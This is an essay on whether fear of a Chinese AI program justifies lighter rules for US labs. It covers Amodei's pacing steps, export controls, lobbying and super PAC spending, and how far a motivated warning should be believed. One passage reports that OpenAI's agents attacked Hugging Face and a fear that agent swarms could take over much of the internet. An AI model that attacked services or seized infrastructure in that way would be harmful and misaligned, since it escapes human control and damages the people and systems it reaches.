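The delays to Chinese models in the autumn of 2026 suggest that the companies depend on American technology. But the United States had tightened its chip controls and moved against distillation at about the same time, so it's unclear whether losing access to chips or to copied answers slowed the companies more.

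Cutting off a follower's access to technology can also speed up its progress in the long run. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes the old argument between people who want to keep American technology at home and people who think strict controls push other countries to build competing products that may end up better. The secret chip project in Shenzhen is the kind of response the second group fears.

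The model also applies to a secret state program, unless the program has found its own methods and has enough chips to use them. Even what it took from Chinese companies would be partly based on American work.

### Slowing down on conditions

Few people at the labs propose that America simply stop and hope. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps that depend less and less on one company's goodwill and more and more on other people's:

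1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of its own employees. They check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

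Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step and asked governments to require it of other labs. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He says the steps need not happen strictly in order, and that pacing does not mean halting training.

He wants to act now because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But he argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could now greatly reduce the risk.

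Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, he fears, those projects would move ahead, take the risks that American labs were avoiding and gain the power to dominate democracies militarily. He called this his "toughest dilemma" on CBS News.

He had described the same problem in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. With a two-year lead, he said, a lab might spend six months making its models safe and still be ahead. If the two sides were level, there would be no good options.

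He wants an extra year or two, but the measured American lead over the best public Chinese models is well under a year. Unreleased American models may extend that lead somewhat, but by his own rule the United States still could not take a full year without a bigger lead or an agreement with China.

Amodei answers that the United States should widen its lead. People's Daily quotes his claim that chip controls and his other measures could do so "significantly over the next 3-5 years". In his second essay on pacing, he again says that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points and supports the three bills that Amodei asks Congress to pass. If the measures work, they would allow more time for safety research, but they would also give Beijing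 more reason to distrust the third step.

Gordon Goldstein thinks China would not join a global pause. In June 2026, he called it perhaps the greatest barrier to controlling AI by agreement. He expects China to resist a deal that would freeze its disadvantage, because the American lead rests mainly on better access to compute and China is determined to erase that lead. He says China's interest in security safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American advantage. He concludes that a global pause is out of reach without China.

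China has since agreed to exchange warnings about incidents, but this only partly changes the picture. Such an agreement does not slow China down, so it is consistent with Goldstein's account. His description of Beijing's motives is also hard to test, since a government that sincerely feared an accident might make the same proposals as one that wanted to slow its rival. Goldstein himself still thinks a collective effort is worth trying, even though it is unlikely to succeed.

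In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) accept that China will refuse any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, but think it would join a better deal. They want the United States to threaten China with trade controls to obtain limits on both countries. This would give China something to gain, unlike Amodei's plan to widen the lead. But the threat could also confirm the suspicions that the commerce ministry expressed, so much would depend on whether Washington offered to lift the pressure in return.

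The first two of Amodei's steps don't need China's consent. Outside evaluators barely slow a lab, and labs in democracies could agree to slow down somewhat while they watched their lead over China. A group of labs that cut their pace by a quarter and reviewed the decision every three months would lose about three weeks of lead between reviews. If the best Chinese models came too close, the labs could speed up again.

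The labs could not watch a secret program in the same way, but they could leave a margin for one. Suppose the best public Chinese company is six months behind and a hidden program might be three months ahead of that company. The labs should then plan as though their lead were three months. If the hidden program copied nothing and kept its pace, the labs could progress 25% slower for a year before it caught up.

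## Does the argument serve industry lobbying?

Companies have used fear of China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, and AI investors now pay for advertising that appeals to the same fear. Almost all of this lobbying is about Chinese companies that compete openly, not secret programs. The lobbying makes the companies unreliable sources on China, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

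### From Facebook to the frontier labs

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the US Senate after a scandal over the misuse of users' data. An Associated Press photograph of his notes showed that, if a senator suggested splitting up the company, he was ready to answer that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". He also told the senators that strict consent rules for facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones.

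The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, traces how this claim spread through three areas of policy, including antitrust and privacy. In 2021, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that antitrust bills to limit the companies' power would harm national security. Twelve former senior defence officials then sent a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. On privacy, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a federal bill could hold the country back in its AI race with China.

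The third area is industrial policy, where companies want government money more than freedom from rules. AI Now thinks the race with China has been perhaps the most effective argument for such funding. In 2021, a commission on AI and national security, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, asked for more research funding. But it also called the concentration of AI in a few big firms a threat to American competitiveness. Fear of China can therefore be an argument for breaking up large companies as well as for protecting them. While American lobbyists were warning against antitrust enforcement at home, China was tightening it against its own companies Alibaba and Tencent.

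*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official, who was in a position to check the claim, later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." Altman was asking for money rather than lighter regulation, but this is the clearest known case of a lab's leader alleging a secret rival program.

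The argument came up again when Congress began to discuss AI laws. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies a theme it calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies promote the country's values and interests. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked senators for "precision regulation", or rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself.

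In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." A year later the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge. Its chief executive said that rushing into state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead."

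The labs made similar claims to the White House in 2025, when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, including one for looser copyright limits on training data. Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. Anthropic also supported maintaining American "dominance," but stressed that the government needed a full picture of what AI could do. Abiri, who quotes all three submissions, thinks that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation." The Senate did resist it that summer, voting 99 to 1 to let states keep their AI laws.

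### Paying for the message

In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political fund that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025).

Leading the Future (2026) reported to the Federal Election Commission that it raised $50.3 million and spent $11.0 million between August and December 2025. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reports that Brockman, his wife, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, so four people supplied nearly all of the money raised. Koltai (2026) reports in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that the fund had raised $125 million by early November 2026 and had passed on about $52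 million of it, mostly to two other super PACs.

That money is weaker evidence about the China argument than its size suggests, because the election advertisements often didn't mention AI. Koltai found one super PAC in the network praising a Democrat in Utah for opposing Trump's movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

Build American AI, the network's advocacy arm, did use China in its messaging. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes its launch as part of a push for federal rules in place of state ones. In May 2026, Wired reported that the group was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and spread fear of Chinese AI. According to a summary of that report in People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), marketing agencies offered about $5,000 for a TikTok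 video, and a sample script had the influencer worry that China would take American jobs and children's data, and declare, "I'm Team USA!" Some influencers did not say who was paying them.

People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, had an obvious interest in this story. But Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based news site, quotes Wired as saying that the campaign paid influencers "to spread pro-AI messaging and stoke fears about China". The American filings also confirm the financial link, since NOTUS reports that Leading the Future gave Build American AI $5 million. The filings don't show what each influencer earned. Citation Needed, which tracks the network's spending, notes that Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors.

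A second campaign probably paid influencers to defend selling Nvidia's chips to China, while the first paid them to warn Americans about Chinese AI. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) identified over 80 people on X who had probably taken money to promote articles. Most of the articles were favourable to the AI industry, and some defended the chip sales. The investigators followed shortened links that passed through the tracking address of a marketing firm, Urban Legend. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, but the investigators couldn't establish who had paid for most of the others.

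The results of this spending are uncertain. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in the November midterms lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the $250 million that AI and cryptocurrency funds spent together. In races close enough for money to matter, most of it went to losing candidates. The industry clearly thinks these campaigns are worth the money, but that is weak evidence that they work.

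### Who promotes the race story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has criticised talk of an AI race for years. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that such talk could itself make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

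His later paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, disputes a stronger claim, that whoever builds advanced AI first will gain a decisive and lasting advantage. He breaks the claim into its assumptions, among them that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can then keep its advantage indefinitely. He thinks the second assumption might become true at some point, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as calling it "plausible". He says the dangerous fiction is that the United States and China are already racing for this advantage, and he fears that people's belief in the story could make it true.

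In April 2026 he and three co-authors, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, published a paper on technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. They traced the story through newspaper advertisements, company documents and congressional testimony, and tracked who moved between companies, foundations and government. Transformer's article, which draws on the paper, describes two groups that used the same story for different ends. Under President Biden, people around Schmidt, Anthropic and several research institutes favoured cutting off China's supply of chips. Under Trump, a group around Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir and other investors favoured deregulation, military contracts and exports.

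The article also disputes the story itself. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy doesn't mention AGI, and its current five-year plan includes only a promise to "explore development paths" towards general AI. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. The lack of pooling counts against premise 1, though Beijing could have deliberately left a secret program out of its public plans.

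A history like this can show who told the story and who gained from it, but not whether the speakers believed what they said or whether officials would have acted differently without them. Transformer's own main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which the article names as a backer of the first group and which has close links with Anthropic. The article discloses this.

### What a motive can and can't prove

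Someone with a stake in a claim may still be right about it. Companies that sell flood defences have a motive to warn about floods, but the risk of flooding is real. Tobacco companies had a motive to deny that smoking caused cancer, and scientists refuted them with evidence about cancer.

The motive matters for how much weight the speaker's word deserves. Suppose that a listener starts with a probability $p$ that a dangerous rival program exists. A speaker would warn about it with probability $a$ if it existed and $b$ if it didn't. After hearing the warning, the listener should believe in the program with probability

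$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

A company that profits from warning about a secret foreign program might give the warning 95% of the time if the program existed and 80% of the time if it didn't. With these invented numbers, the warning would raise a listener's estimate that the program exists from 30% to only about 34%. An analyst with nothing to gain might give the same warning 80% of the time if the program existed and 20% if it didn't, which would raise the estimate to about 63%. If the listener then learned that a company had paid the analyst, the estimate should fall back towards 34%, or at worst to 30%. It shouldn't fall further, because a paid warning isn't evidence that the program doesn't exist.

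The same reasoning applies to the influencers. Eighty people repeating one client's article are a single witness, however many followers they have.

A lobbyist's sincerity also has little bearing on the later premises. Whether an incident report delays a lab by five days or five months depends on the report, and anyone can check the delay without knowing the lobbyist's motives. Companies know more than outsiders about what compliance costs them, so their figures deserve attention, but they should show how they calculated them.

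### A test of consistency

People can hide their motives more easily than their positions. Besides leaving American labs alone, someone who truly feared a secret Chinese program would want to keep advanced chips out of China, because a hidden program would need them. They would also want labs to protect their weights, since stealing them would be the program's best shortcut, and intelligence agencies to look harder for the program.

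Chip export controls are the best test because they require somebody to give up money. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites estimates that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Imports could therefore make an enormous difference. The China specialist Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that export controls and a lack of capital were holding Chinese labs back.

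By the earlier estimates of delay, chip sales that cut the American compute advantage from ten times to two would shorten the American lead by nearly 14 months, while rules that made training 2% more expensive would shorten it by about five days. Someone who cared only about that lead should be about 80 times as concerned about the chip sales as about the rules.

| Speaker | Position on rules for labs | Position on chips for China |
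|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Praised the repeal of Biden's AI order, citing competition from DeepSeek | Prefers Chinese AI to run on American chips |
| Meta | Funds a group that cites China against state laws | Its trade group opposes tighter controls |
| Nvidia | Signed the voluntary White House accord | Calls export controls "misguided" |
| Eric Schmidt's groups | Prefer "non-regulatory approaches" | Asked for tighter controls on chipmaking machines |
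| Anthropic | Wants outside evaluators and some legal duties | Wants tighter controls |
| Biden administration | Ordered labs to report safety tests | Restricted advanced chips from 2022 |

Nvidia sells the chips, so its claim that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world" is unsurprising. Meta is a less obvious case. Rendall and colleagues quote Zuckerberg's call in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Export controls are the main American policy for slowing rivals, yet the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Meta, Amazon and Microsoft among others, has pushed back against strengthening them. A trade group doesn't speak for each member on every issue, so this tension doesn't prove bad faith.

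Sacks has a respectable reason for selling the chips, since strict controls may push China to build its own sooner. An essay in Phenomenal World (2025) likewise argues that Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But this reasoning is a poor answer to the fear of a hidden program, because a chip sold to a Chinese company today can end up in a guarded data centre next year, while the benefits of China's dependence on American suppliers would come slowly.

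Sacks also says the United States wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning its chips, models and software. A secret program has no customers, so it can't win by that definition. Amadori and colleagues separate people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest from people who expect AI to transform the economy without overturning the balance of power. Only the first group has much reason to worry about a hidden laboratory. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". An official who believes that can worry about market share, but shouldn't reject lab rules on the ground that Beijing might secretly reach superintelligence first.

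The Trump administration's record is mixed. It allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, then in November 2026 restricted Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad.

The test doesn't always catch people who oppose rules. Schmidt's groups asked for tighter controls, more spending on defence AI and light regulation, which are consistent demands for somebody who fears China. And a speaker who fails the test may not have thought the issue through. The test can show that a speaker cares less about China than they claim, but not whether a Chinese program exists.

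### The case against the labs that want rules

Labs that ask for regulation are also accused of serving their own interests. Critics say these labs want rules that only a rich company can afford to follow, and that they warn of catastrophe to shut out competitors. When Altman suggested to the Senate in May 2023 that the government license the most powerful models, critics saw an established company asking the state to keep out newcomers.

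The suspicion is economically sound. A $25 million compliance bill is about 4% of annual revenue for a lab that earns $600 million and 0.05% for one that earns $50 billion. A licence would do more damage to a newcomer, because the newcomer would have to pay staff and rent chips while it waited for permission to sell anything.

Exemptions for small companies weaken much of the charge that established labs support regulation to keep out newcomers. The heavier duties in California and New York start at $500 million in revenue, so they apply to Anthropic but not to most start-ups. The charge is stronger against licensing, or against audits that only a few firms are qualified to carry out. Rules can also slow down an established lab's closest rivals, which are also large, and a lab that already does the required tests loses least when they become mandatory.

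Labs that support AI regulation also spend heavily on politics. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules and opposes Leading the Future. Koltai found that super PACs funded by Public First Action behaved much like their opponents, supporting a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with advertisements that didn't mention AI. Public First Action doesn't have to disclose its donors either. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes both camps in its total of more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors before the midterms. The centre, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, regards both camps as a small group of rich donors buying influence over their own regulation.

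Anthropic has also used the Chinese threat to argue for its own policies. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, welcomes Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators and his wish for the heads of the AI companies to coordinate, but objects to the "saber-rattling with China" in the September essay. He says Amodei implied without evidence that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. He also calls distillation "a commercial concern" that Amodei presents as a threat to national security.

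Distillation can be both a commercial and a security problem. Anthropic loses money when a competitor trains on its models' answers, and a state program could use the same method to get close to the frontier. Shultz's point about evidence is stronger, because Chinese regulators have restrained their own companies, and Chinese officials and scientists have warned about AI's dangers. Anthropic easily passes the consistency test, since it wants chip controls, better security and rules for itself. But this is less impressive because all of these positions also suit the company. Chip controls, for example, would weaken Chinese companies that sell cheaper models.

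Private investors can also profit from the threat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay in 2024 urging a trillion-dollar effort to stay ahead of China. Soon afterwards he started a fund, now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

The opposite claim, that the Chinese threat is hype, helps Beijing, because the American government may relax its chip controls if Americans believe it. The People's Daily Online article used Wired's report about paid influencers to dismiss the American intelligence agencies' assessment of China as "hysterical" and to present CAISI's measurements of Chinese models as part of the same campaign. The influencers' scripts are no reason to doubt those measurements, which others can compare with the results of their own tests.

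Some American investors have used Beijing's interest against their local opponents. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that wealthy technology investors suspect China of paying activists to fight data centres, despite a lack of evidence. Domino Theory quotes Samm Sacks, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, who thinks Chinese state media are probably exploiting complaints that Americans already had. A resident who objects to a noisy data centre has the same complaint whether or not state media repeat it.

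### Officials and analysts outside the labs

Many people who own no share in an AI lab worry about Chinese AI. Feith, who works at a think tank, wants to preserve the American chip advantage. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". The intelligence agencies expect China to try to take the lead by 2030. These people could all be mistaken, but lobbying by OpenAI's president doesn't explain why they agree.

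The people who warn about foreign AI programs and those who criticize the warnings are independent to varying degrees. Jacob Helberg, who told Reuters in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, has advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI systems to armed forces. One foundation funds Transformer and has also funded CSET and the RAND Corporation, two research institutes that shaped Biden's policy. The same donor therefore supports some of the people on both sides, so it is safer to look at what each side measured.

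The conclusions these officials and analysts reached also matter more than their number. By Feith's figures, China is badly short of chips, which counts against a secret program at the frontier. Biden's officials feared China enough to restrict its access to chips in 2022, and a year later they ordered American labs to share the results of safety tests with the government. They evidently didn't think that a foreign rival made domestic rules pointless.
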